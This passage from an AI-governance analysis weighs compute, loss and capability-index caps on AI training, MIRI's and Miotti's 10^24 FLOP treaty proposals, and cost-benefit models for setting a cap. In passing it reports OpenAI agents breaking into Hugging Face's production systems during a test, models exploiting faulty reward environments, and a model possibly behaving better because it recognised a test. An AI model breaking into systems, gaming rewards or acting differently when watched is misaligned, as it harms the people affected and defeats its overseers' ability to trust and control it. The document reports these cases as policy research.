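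Eliezer Yudkowsky raised a different problem, writing that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki matched abilities to loss levels after seeing the abilities, which anyone can do with a smooth curve and a list of events. He made his forecast for 0.68 to 0.70 in advance, but he doesn't know which abilities to expect there and thinks perhaps nobody is testing for them. The forecast would be hard to prove wrong, and a regulator could not tell from it whether 0.70 is safe.

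### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers had argued for years about abilities that appear suddenly before OpenAI published its curve. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. GPT-3's arithmetic was one of its examples. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer et al., 2023) provided the main evidence that the scoring made abilities seem to appear suddenly. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gave partial credit. When GPT-3's arithmetic was rescored, it improved smoothly with model size.

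Under all-or-nothing scoring, a model that gets each step of a task right with probability p has a p^k chance of completing all k steps. For ten steps, this is 0.1% when p is 0.5, 35% when p is 0.9 and 90% when p is 0.99. Even if p improves gradually, most of the gain in finished tasks comes after p passes 0.9.

Researchers in 2025 and 2026 shifted from the question of scoring to whether loss and ability move together at all. Twice in recent years, one has changed pace without the other. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in its capability index to April 2024, around when models trained to reason at length arrived. OpenAI's loss barely moved in that period, and by thezvi's reading of the chart, it differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. In 2026, loss fell sharply with no matching break in the capability indices.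 METR's tentative explanation, as summarised in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), is that models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer.

Ivanov measured the drift by predicting each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its loss before post-training and its release date. Among models with the same loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best downloadable models improved by 13.3 points a year overall. Slightly more than half of the progress would therefore have continued under a fixed limit on loss, though the uncertainty range is 35% to 75%. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss but, as Kaplan noted in reply to Pachocki, very different scores on Anthropic's index.

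If these results carry over to the leading companies' models, no ability is tied to a fixed loss. A model with a loss of 0.76 today can do things that a model with the same loss could not have done with the post-training methods of 2024. Developers could also game the limit. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity but could still be arbitrarily capable.

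### Loss, skill and harm

Much of the disagreement about sharp points comes from treating loss, skill and harm as one quantity. Loss measures prediction error, skill is success at a particular task, and harm is the damage that results when people or other systems use that skill. Any of them can change smoothly while another jumps.

With fixed methods, loss falls smoothly as compute grows. Skill on a single task usually follows an S-curve, rising from near zero and levelling off near the maximum. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* shows this for a mathematics test and a programming test as models receive more compute for answering. On a logarithmic axis, the middle of each curve looks straight, and the bends appear only when the chart covers a wider range. Whether such a rise counts as a jump depends on the scale. Suppose a skill takes two orders of magnitude of training compute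 to go from useless to reliable. Someone choosing a cap anywhere between 10^24 and 10^32 FLOP could reasonably treat that rise as a single point, but a regulator watching developers add half an order of magnitude a year would see it happen gradually over four years.

An index that averages hundreds of tests hides even abrupt changes, because each test's S-curve rises at a different point and the average climbs steadily. A count of solved open problems tends to make changes look more abrupt than they are. People have failed to solve these problems, so a model scores nothing until it surpasses people in some respect. It can then quickly solve many of them, including those just beyond human reach. The burst of mathematical results near 0.76 may therefore reflect a steady gain in skill that crossed the human level.

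Harm can rise more or less abruptly than skill. A person building a biological weapon has to complete a chain of steps, so the p^k calculation applies, and a modest gain in the reliability of each step could turn near-certain failure into a real chance of success. In contrast, thousands of people attempt fraud with varying competence, so better models would raise the total damage gradually. There is therefore more reason to assume a sharp point when setting a cap to prevent weapons than when setting one to prevent fraud, but neither assumption follows from the shape of the loss curve.

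### Automated AI research

The main argument for a sharp change in harm is that AI could speed up its own development. Suppose that every unit of progress by human researchers produces a model that contributes a further r units, which contribute r² more, and so on. If r is below 1, the total is

1 + r + r² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − r).

When r is 0.5, AI doubles the progress that people make. When r is 0.9, it multiplies that progress by ten, and at 1 or above the total grows without limit. AI's skill at research could improve smoothly, yet the consequences would change abruptly as r approached 1. The chips and time needed for experiments would eventually limit this growth, but possibly not until long after the models had become dangerous.

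Pachocki thinks that something like the burst in mathematics could happen in pretraining research as soon as 2027, and he doubts that monitoring and alignment research would keep up. OpenAI has some evidence that its agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, are becoming more useful for research. The Chinese technology site 虎嗅网 reports in *留给人类的时间不多了，AI领域2027年或迎来“雪崩式”加速* (2026) that the agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in March 2026 and 46% by October. By September, OpenAI counted 3.1 workdays of agent labour for every human workday, according to *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026). Both figures measure activity, but r depends on how much of that activity produces better models.

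In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2024) doubts that AI assistance explains the acceleration seen so far, observing that OpenAI and Anthropic have each sped up only once on the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's did in late 2025. Nobody credited AI agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. Anthropic may simply have scaled up reinforcement learning for reasoning a year after OpenAI did. This is a good reason not to read today's trend as the start of a feedback loop, but it doesn't show that r will stay low.

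As Davidson's model implied, a cap has to stay below the compute at which this feedback begins. Otherwise a legal model just under the cap could find training methods so much better that the danger level drops below the cap, and the next legal run would be dangerous.

### What a harmless run teaches

A government that makes one decision about one training run can ignore whether danger begins at a sharp point or rises smoothly. In the running example, someone who believes in a sharp point thinks there is a 16% chance that it is at or below 10^26 FLOP. Someone who rejects sharp points might believe instead that any run at 10^26 FLOP has a 16% chance of ending in disaster, and that the chance rises smoothly with more compute. If the two agree on the percentage at every level of compute and on the costs, they will choose the same cap.

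The sharp and gradual assumptions lead to different risk estimates after the first harmless run. If danger begins at a sharp point, a harmless run at 10^26 FLOP proves that the point lies higher, so further runs of the same kind are safe. If the risk is gradual, the developer may have been lucky. Suppose each run at this level carries a risk of either 6% or 26%, with equal probability, which again averages 16%. A harmless run is slightly more probable if the true figure is 6%, so the estimated risk of the next run falls, but only to about 15%.

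| Runs at 10^26 FLOP | Sharp point, location unknown | Gradual risk |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the first run is disastrous | 16% | 16% |
| Chance for the second, if the first was harmless | 0% | 15% |
| Chance of at least one disaster in ten runs | 16% | 71% |

The bottom row matters most for policy. Only the size of the largest run counts if danger begins at a sharp point, but the number of runs also counts if risk rises gradually. In that case, a government might ration permits for runs near the cap or set the cap lower to account for many developers. Radiation regulators plan as though risk rises gradually and no dose is entirely safe.

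One drawback of a sharp point is that it may give no warning. If risk rose gradually, small accidents would probably come before large ones, and a government could respond to the small ones. With a sharp point, a long record of harmless runs could be followed by disaster at the next increase in compute. The clearance from a harmless run is also narrower than the table implies, since it covers only the methods used in that run and the abilities that were tested.

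Nothing published so far shows which shape a drafter should assume, and the shape may differ between weapons, fraud and automated research. Pachocki's proposal has the advantage of not depending on the shape, because it would let developers pass a limit once they could monitor their models well enough. A rule that raised the cap after every harmless run would rely on a sharp point that may not exist.

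## Claude models below 10^26 FLOP: how loosely compute tracks capability

On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that outsiders tend to overestimate how much compute the company needs to train its models. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP, and many took far less. He gave no totals for individual models. IT之家 reports that he expected the disclosure to help Anthropic's competitors but thought the subject too important to keep secret.

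According to backslashN, the figure includes both pretraining and reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on that post, pointed out that "most" allows exceptions, and that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may have taken more than 10^26 FLOP. The announcement mainly changed his view of the Opus 4 models, one tier down. He had guessed that training them took about 50,000 H100 chips' worth of compute, and now guesses half that.

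Kaplan, writing on the same day, went further and argued that a developer with no limits on its internal research might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese AI news site 机器之心, gives the fullest account of his argument. He thinks better algorithms now account for most of the growth in capability, so total training compute has become a much worse guide to capability than loss. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it.

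If Kaplan is right, a treaty that capped training runs at 10^26 FLOP could fail to stop frontier models from improving. It could also miss hidden projects. The AI Futures Project's plan for an international agreement would make algorithmic advances public. It assumes that inspectors can monitor every chip cluster large enough to exploit them. backslashN worries that smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be enough. Nesov replied that this depends on where the dangerous capabilities begin, and estimated that matching Fable 5.0 with the newest methods would still take about 10^26 FLOP.

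### Where the slack comes from

Two models trained with the same counted compute can differ greatly in ability, partly because one used better algorithms and data. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to show how a company would probably measure the gain. If it trains a model in 2026 with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the result, the new methods have cut the compute needed by a factor of about three. Some methods help large runs much more than small ones. In another of Davidson's examples, a new design cuts the compute needed by a factor of 4 at 10^25 FLOP but only 1.1 at 10^20. A low cap might therefore also reduce what developers gain from better algorithms.

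Anthropic's data give some idea of how quickly methods improve. Fable 5, released in June 2026, had a loss of 0.250 and scored 169.9 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. By September, Opus 5.5 had a loss of 0.243 and a score of 177.4, although Opus models are smaller than Fable models. Without compute totals for the two models, outsiders can't tell how much of this improvement came from better methods rather than longer training.

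Reinforcement learning adds ability that loss does not measure. Kaplan shows this by comparing the losses Pachocki published for OpenAI's models with those models' scores on Anthropic's index, and he does the same for three Claude models. The OpenAI and Claude losses are not comparable with each other.

| Model | Loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
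| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. These pairs are direct evidence against a limit on loss or on pretraining compute alone. They are weaker evidence against a cap on total compute, because reinforcement learning also takes compute and OpenAI has not disclosed how much it used for o1 or o3.

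Developers can also get around a compute cap by distillation, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Nesov suspects that Opus 4.8 was partly distilled from Mythos 5. If every country had obeyed a cap from the beginning, no model above it would exist to learn from. But several models already exceed 10^25 FLOP, so if a treaty set the cap there today, developers could keep distilling from those models unless the treaty also forbade it. Lifland and colleagues say that slowing American companies would have the useful side effect of leaving Chinese companies with weaker models to distil from.

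Compute spent when a model is used, which a training cap doesn't limit, can also add ability. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of reasoning puzzles, within the test's standard budget. With 172 times as much compute, it scored 87.5%, according to an announcement by François Chollet, a co-founder of the organisation that runs the test, quoted in Willison (2024). The extra compute roughly halved the error rate without further training. It also raised the cost of every answer, which would deter someone who wanted to run millions of copies but might not deter someone who needed a few good answers about a weapon.

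The last reason compute tracks capability loosely is the research that precedes the counted run. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You estimates the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At about $1 million per 10^24 FLOP, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $100 million, or 1% of that. Much of the $10 billion goes to serving customers, but if a tenth went to experiments, that would buy ten times the compute of such a run.

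Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of what these experiments contribute:

rate of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

With the same labour, quadrupling research compute would make progress about 1.9 times as fast. When Tadepalli accounts for growth in research compute, AI's share of Anthropic's recent acceleration falls from METR's figure of 80% to less than half, and he concludes that this favours rules that restrict research compute. A cap on single runs would not restrict it, since a company could run any number of experiments below the cap.

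### How much precision a cap can claim

Two growth rates allow a rough conversion of the gaps in Kaplan's table into effective compute. Ivanov found that the best downloadable models gained 13.3 index points a year, and Epoch AI estimates that effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year. If both rates describe the same progress, the 15.5-point gap between GPT-4o and o1 corresponds to about a 16-fold difference in effective compute, and the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 to about a 50-fold difference. The two rates come from different sets of models, so these estimates could easily be off by a factor of three. Still, they suggest that models with nearly the same pretraining can differ by one to two orders of magnitude in effective compute.

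Suppose the distribution in the running example describes the danger level for methods outsiders know about, and the best company secretly gets more from each FLOP. The table gives the chance that this company's largest lawful run is dangerous under a cap of 10^25 FLOP.

| Secret advantage in effective compute | Chance that a run at the cap is dangerous |
|---|---|
| None | 6.7% |
| Tenfold | 16% |
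| Hundredfold | 31% |

By comparison, raising the cap from 10^25 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP, with no secret advantage, increases the chance only from 6.7% to about 10%. Whether the first digit is 1 or 3 therefore matters much less than the uncertainty negotiators would be leaving out. Nobody knows enough to justify a cap to one significant figure, and even the power of ten is doubtful. The treaty still needs an exact number so that inspectors can tell whether somebody has broken it, but that number is not an equally exact estimate of where danger begins.

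The loose link between compute and capability is also a reason to set a lower cap. If the secret advantage is equally likely to be anywhere from zero to two orders of magnitude, the cap that carries a 1% risk falls from about 2 × 10^23 FLOP to about 1.4 × 10^22. Most of this roughly fifteenfold reduction comes from the average advantage, a factor of ten, and the rest comes from the wider spread.

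### Hooker's critique and the replies

Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the AI company Cohere, made the general case against compute limits in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). The United States and the European Union had recently adopted thresholds that triggered duties for developers, and she called these shortsighted and likely to fail. She wrote that the relationship between compute and risk was highly uncertain and changing quickly, and that the thresholds relied on predictions nobody could make about what models could do at each scale. Small new models were already beating much larger old ones, and developers were improving models after pretraining with little extra compute. If governments kept thresholds, she wanted them to change with the field and use several measures of risk instead of one.

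Defenders of thresholds could accept most of this. Heim and Koessler, for instance, wanted compute only as a first filter. If the filter catches a harmless model, the developer loses some time on tests and paperwork, and regulators can adjust the threshold later. Comparing a small new model with a large old one also doesn't show that compute has stopped mattering, because among models of the same year that use similar methods, the one trained with more compute is usually still better.

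These replies are weaker in 2026, because even a crude filter has to catch the most dangerous models. During a test of hacking ability at OpenAI, a group of AI agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to IT之家, McCandlish said this incident fell outside regulation because the rules relied on a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The replies support a cap even less, because a cap has no tests behind it to correct its mistakes.

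### Limits on something other than FLOP

Pachocki's proposed limit on loss would at least account for better pretraining methods, which lower loss even when compute stays the same. For this reason, a METR researcher who posts as Tenobrus, quoted by thezvi, considers loss a much better basis for pacing than compute alone. Kaplan calls loss "an excellent research tool" but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit. One is that loss doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning, so a loss limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

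Loss is also easy to manipulate. A developer could change how it ends pretraining, or train partly on a different objective, and get a higher loss without weakening the finished model. Customers don't pay for low loss, so this would cost the developer almost nothing.

The third drawback Kaplan raises is that a cap on pretraining alone would push companies towards reinforcement learning. They would train smaller base models more heavily with rewards, and might even slip next-word prediction into that later stage. He thinks this could be more dangerous, because a model trained with badly designed rewards learns to pursue a high score. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments (practice tasks in which a model earns rewards) and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

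Kaplan's evidence that pretraining is the safer route comes from automated audits of four models that went through post-training together. The score for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest (lower is better). He concedes that this evidence is preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 showed the most awareness that it might be in a test and could have behaved better as a result. But OpenAI finds that models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts this but expects the models that do the monitoring to improve as well.

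Four models from one company are too little evidence to show which stage of training is riskier. But the point about incentives doesn't depend on those models, and MIRI's separate cap on post-training is one way to address it.

A limit on a capability index would count gains from every stage of training. The index uses a statistical method that examiners use to compare people who sat different tests. The notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describe how the method estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability together, so a model can be scored without taking every test. Kaplan thinks an index is harder to manipulate than loss, because a company that wants to look weaker must sell a worse product or lie.

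An index can't fully replace a cap, because it scores only finished models. Tests hard enough to show a model's limits are also running out. METR's latest assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), says in its full title that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". The LessWrong post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* explains that companies justify releasing models partly by showing that they can't do certain things, and a test that every new model passes no longer shows this. One remedy the post considers is to test models on problems that nobody has solved.

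Small differences in method could also determine whether a model breaks the rule. Anthropic scores o3 at 149, while Epoch AI scores it at 147, so a limit of 148 would forbid the model under Anthropic's version of the index and permit it under Epoch AI's. Anthropic also tested its own models in their best internal set-up and OpenAI's in their public one, which makes close comparisons between the two companies' models unreliable.

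The AI Futures Project would limit research instead of models. Lifland and colleagues suggest that the US government require each company to spend at least 70% of its compute on serving outside customers and at least 25% on safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share, so they would gain little by hiding other work in it. Auditors inside the companies would check the shares, and the government would adjust them as scores on a capability index rose. An alternative in the same proposal would let companies use a model for AI research only if it had finished training perhaps nine months earlier.

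These shares would be a large change from current practice. Safety research took 6% of the compute Anthropic spent on AI research and development in one week of July 2026, according to *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (박정환, 2026), a Korean summary of the company's figures. The proposed 25% is a share of all the company's compute, including what it uses to serve customers.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) describe how to check such shares. A company would log every job on its chips, with the owner, the code and the data. AI and human reviewers would then sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. Every two weeks, the company might publish the totals and descriptions of perhaps 30 projects chosen at random from those it had classed as other work, and an outside auditor would verify them. Dean and Larsen admit that a company determined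 to cheat could defeat this basic version, perhaps by doing research on unlogged chips or labeling capabilities work as something else. They think auditors could keep the error to about 6% with further measures. If a rule limited capabilities research to 5% of a company's compute, an error that size could hide more research than the rule allows.

Even honest companies would have trouble applying the labels, since much safety research also makes models more useful. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) note that the most robust definition would count everything an AI company does as capabilities work. They propose a narrower one so that companies can still do safety research and serve customers. They would rather count harmless work by mistake than miss work that speeds up progress.

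Limiting research to a fixed share of a company's compute also becomes less restrictive as the company grows. If Anthropic's compute quadruples in a year, as its spending now does, 5% of the new total equals 20% of the old one. The government would have to keep cutting the share to hold research compute steady, and even steady research would keep lowering the amount of training compute at which models become dangerous.

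## The 10^24 FLOP treaty proposals: the costs of too low and too high

Two groups have drafted treaties that cap training compute, both at 10^24 FLOP. Their choice rests on judgements about how bad it would be to set the cap too low or too high, not on a calculation. A short calculation shows what those judgements would have to be for 10^24 FLOP to be the best cap.

### The 2023 proposal

Shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit, Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *Taking control*, urged governments to forbid training above 10^24 FLOP, which they described as around the size of ChatGPT. The only exception would be an international laboratory that studied how to control very capable AI. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, turned the idea into treaty articles. Governments would ban models above 10^24 FLOP, regulate developers of models above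 10^21, and meet at least once a year in Geneva to review the limits, which Miotti expected to fall as algorithms improved. The ban covers possession and use as well as development, so it would have outlawed GPT-4, which was already on sale. An international agency could lift the ban if it had compelling evidence that it could build superintelligence safely.

Miotti and Wasil gave several reasons for choosing 10^24 FLOP. Hans Moravec's 1998 brain comparisons had pointed to human-level AI in the 2020s. GPT-4 had scored in the 90th percentile on the American bar exam, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028. Most AI development needed far less than 10^24 FLOP, so the cap would not affect it. These are reasons for a low cap, but they support 10^23 or 10^25 about as well. Miotti and Wasil also confused the two errors in this passage, writing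 that a threshold set too low could let someone develop human-level AI, when that is the risk of setting it too high.

### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's treaty is far more detailed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. It defines superintelligence as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". The agreement would cap training at 10^24 FLOP and post-training at 10^23, and require supervision of every run between 10^22 and 10^24.

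A developer in that supervised band would have to report its code, data and expected FLOP before starting. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the run could use only techniques on an approved list. The coalition's technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and order a halt if it saw worrying abilities. Anyone could train freely below 10^22 FLOP, which 16 H100 chips could perform in about a week.

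The technical body could authorise runs above the limits for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars. People could keep using existing models, including the 50 to 100 that had exceeded 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. The head of the technical body could change the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both agreed to keep it. Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses that need further study. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) repeated the numbers unchanged in May.

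Arms treaties have set limits below what already existed. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the displacement of warships and required its signatories to scrap dozens of large ones. A 1974 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, partly to hinder work on larger warheads.

### Why MIRI chose 10^24

MIRI aims to let the world have the most advanced AI it can without adding substantially to the risk of catastrophe. Because nobody knows where danger begins, it says adopting its cap would mean "taking a gamble" that nobody could build superintelligence with 10^24 FLOP and the methods that existed before the agreement. A second gamble is that nobody doing illegal research would find methods good enough to build it with 10^22 FLOP, the level at which monitoring starts.

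MIRI's next reason for a low cap is the state of the frontier. In late 2025, AI companies had begun to say they could not rule out that their models gave novices substantial help with biological or chemical weapons, and OpenAI was planning to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. MIRI's last main reason is caution. It argues that a driver in fog who knows there is a cliff ahead, but has almost no idea how far away it is, should "slam on the brakes". The analogy is persuasive partly because a driver loses so little by braking, and critics of a low cap mostly dispute how much society would lose by imposing one.

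MIRI also weighed some less important considerations. It expected an agreement to take one or two years to come into force, and wanted a lower cap to allow for algorithmic improvements in that time. Ease of monitoring favours a higher cap, because 100,000 chips are harder to hide than 1,000, but MIRI gave this little weight. MIRI wants to prevent superintelligence rather than stop all progress beyond the frontier, but since it can't tell how far beyond the frontier the danger lies, it recommends staying below the frontier anyway.

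In November 2025, MIRI judged that frontier models "aren't yet dangerous in the relevant sense". Since then, OpenAI's agents have broken into another company's production systems during a test, METR has estimated that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, and OpenAI has paused training of its top models. These events don't show superintelligence, but they make it harder to treat the frontier as a safe reference point. The frontier may also be closer to the cap than it looked. Grok 4 took about 500 times as much compute as MIRI would allow, but some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 took less than 100 times the allowed amount.

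A year of better methods has also reduced the safety margin in MIRI's cap. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and MIRI still counted it as near the state of the art in August 2025. If the compute needed has fallen threefold a year for two years, about 3 × 10^23 FLOP should now be enough to match it, well within the cap.

### What each error costs

If the cap is too high, the worst outcome is human extinction. A less extreme failure is that somebody trains a model that can do AI research by itself. Governments would then have to control how people use the model as well as what they train, and Scher and colleagues say that controlling use would require more invasive measures.

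If the cap is too low, people forgo medicines, scientific discoveries and income that safe models would have brought. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would also give up its lead in AI, that inspections could leak secrets, and that governments would gain powers over researchers and data centres that they could abuse. They respond to the concern about abuse by arguing that without an agreement, perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence.

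A low cap also makes cheating easier, because a forbidden run needs fewer chips, and more tempting, because a country that breaks the rules gains more over those that obey. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists other ways a pause could backfire. Work might move to secret programmes, to less scrupulous countries or to the military. Chips and algorithms might keep improving in the meantime, so that AI advances explosively once the pause ends. A cap that is too low could therefore lead to the same catastrophe as one that is too high.

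But unused chips might not always make things worse. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) presents a model in which a laboratory that resumes with more compute gets through the later, more dangerous stages faster, and so is exposed to their risks for less time. In its main scenario, a 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard (roughly a 3% chance of disaster) while the laboratory waits, and removes 0.20 afterwards. A 12-month pause that begins after month 12.8 increases the total hazard, because the laboratory spends the year holding a more dangerous model. These results assume that the risk of each advance grows only in proportion to speed. If it grows faster than that, catching up quickly could add risk.

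### The best cap in the running example

The running example, in which T has a mean of 28 and a standard deviation of 2, can show how the two errors trade off. Suppose that losses grow with the distance between the cap and T. Each order of magnitude by which the cap is too high costs a, and each by which it is too low costs b. Write F(c) for the chance that T is at or below a cap of 10^c FLOP. Raising the cap slightly then does harm at rate a with probability F(c) and good at rate b with probability 1 − F(c). The best cap is where the two balance:

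a × F(c) = b × (1 − F(c)), so F(c) = b ÷ (a + b).

If setting the cap too high is 19 times as bad as setting it too low, the best cap is at the 5th percentile of the distribution for where danger begins, which is 10^24.7 FLOP. If it is 99 times as bad, the best cap is at the first percentile, about 10^23.3 FLOP.

This rule treats a slight overshoot as slightly bad. That may suit harms such as fraud, which grow with the ability of the models, but a model able to destroy humanity is no less deadly because its training only just passed T. For a harm of that kind, suppose that crossing T costs a fixed amount L and that each extra order of magnitude of compute is worth v. Raising the cap by a small step brings in v times the step. It also adds a chance of disaster equal to the step times f(c), the probability density of T at the cap. The best cap is where the gain equals the expected loss:

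v = L × f(c).

If L is 100 times v, the density at the cap must be 0.01 per order of magnitude. In the running example this happens at about 10^23.1 FLOP, where the total chance of disaster is 0.7%. (The density is also 0.01 near 10^32.9, on the far side of the peak, but that is the worst place to stop.)

Both rules also work backwards, giving the stakes that would make a particular cap the best one.

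| Cap | Cost of overshooting relative to undershooting (a ÷ b) | Cost of disaster relative to one order of magnitude (L ÷ v) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 160 | 114 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 43 | 37 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 14 | 15 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 5 | 8 |

On these numbers, 10^24 FLOP is a moderate choice. Anyone who takes L to mean extinction would probably put it far above 37v. At 1,000v the best cap is 10^21.5, and at 10,000v it is 10^20.2, less than one A100 chip performs in a week. MIRI can treat extinction as the loss at stake and still accept 10^24 because it expects models at that level to be safe with current algorithms. It must therefore give less probability to very low values of T than the running example does. Nobody has good evidence about the density at such low values, so an answer like 10^20.2 depends more on the assumed bell curve than on anything known about AI.

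The answer also depends on the spread of the distribution and on the chance that crossing T does no harm. A model with a dangerous ability might turn out to be easy to control, or nobody might misuse it. If the chance of no harm is 50%, the expected harm from crossing T is half of L. The table gives the best cap when L is 100v.

| Chance that crossing T does no harm | Standard deviation 1 | Standard deviation 2 | Standard deviation 3 |
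|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10^25.3 | 10^23.1 | 10^21.2 |
| 50% | 10^25.6 | 10^23.7 | 10^22.2 |
| 90% | 10^26.3 | 10^25.6 | 10^25.7 |

The bottom row assumes that nobody can afford a run of 10^33 FLOP, which would cost about a quadrillion dollars at today's prices. Two people who agree about the stakes can choose caps four orders of magnitude apart because one is more confident about T. Optimism about control makes little difference until it is strong. Moving from certain harm to even odds raises the caps in the middle column by only 0.6 orders of magnitude. But at a 95% chance of no harm, with a standard deviation of 2, no cap is worth having, because the expected loss from each small increase is always smaller than the gain.

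The calculation so far leaves out evasion and collapse. To include collapse, suppose that lowering the cap by one order of magnitude adds 5 percentage points to the chance that the agreement collapses, and that half of all collapses end in disaster. Each such reduction then adds 0.025L to the expected loss. With L at 100v, that is 2.5v, more than the forgone benefits, and the best cap rises from 10^23.1 to about 10^24.3. At 10 percentage points it would be about 10^24.9. The 5-point figure is invented, but the risk of collapse seems a better argument against a very low cap than lost income, because anyone who thinks disaster would be an enormous loss should care a great deal about whether the treaty survives.

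### Faster growth against the risk of extinction

Economists have tried to estimate what AI's benefits are worth compared with the risk of extinction. In the simplest model of Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, AI raises growth to 10% a year but brings a fixed yearly chance of killing everyone. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. According to Jones, a society should keep using AI as long as

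yearly extinction risk × (value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption) ≤ growth rate.

At a yearly risk of 1%, the left side is 6%, so using AI is worthwhile. At 2%, it is 12%, so the society should stop using AI at once. Jones chose both risk levels for illustration.

Even at a 1% annual risk of extinction, the society should stop eventually, because as people grow richer they value their lives more relative to further income. How soon depends on how quickly extra income loses its value, which economists describe with a number called γ. If γ is 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, and the society should use AI for 40 years. By then incomes have risen 55-fold and the accumulated risk of extinction has reached one in three. If γ is 2, well-being has a ceiling, and the society should stop after four and a half years, with incomes up 57% and a 4% risk of extinction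 over that period.

Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk when people adopt AI. It also allows for AI that halves the death rate, and for a singularity in which income immediately becomes infinite. The table gives the largest chance of extinction worth accepting in each case.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite income | Infinite income, death rate halved |
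|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

Wealth alone is a weak argument for accepting the risk unless γ is close to 1. With γ at 2, even infinite income raises the acceptable risk only from 4.9% to 7.1%. Longer lives are a much stronger argument, since a lower death rate and a lower chance of extinction both reduce the chance of dying. In the running example, a 4.9% risk corresponds to a cap of about 10^24.7 FLOP and a 29% risk to about 10^26.9. These are break-even points, so the best cap would be lower. But a model trained under such a cap might not produce the growth or medical advances that justified the risk.

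Giving more weight to the future does not always favour caution either. With infinite income, γ at 2 and no effect on death rates, it lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. When AI also halves the death rate, giving the future more weight raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because a vast number of future people also get longer lives.

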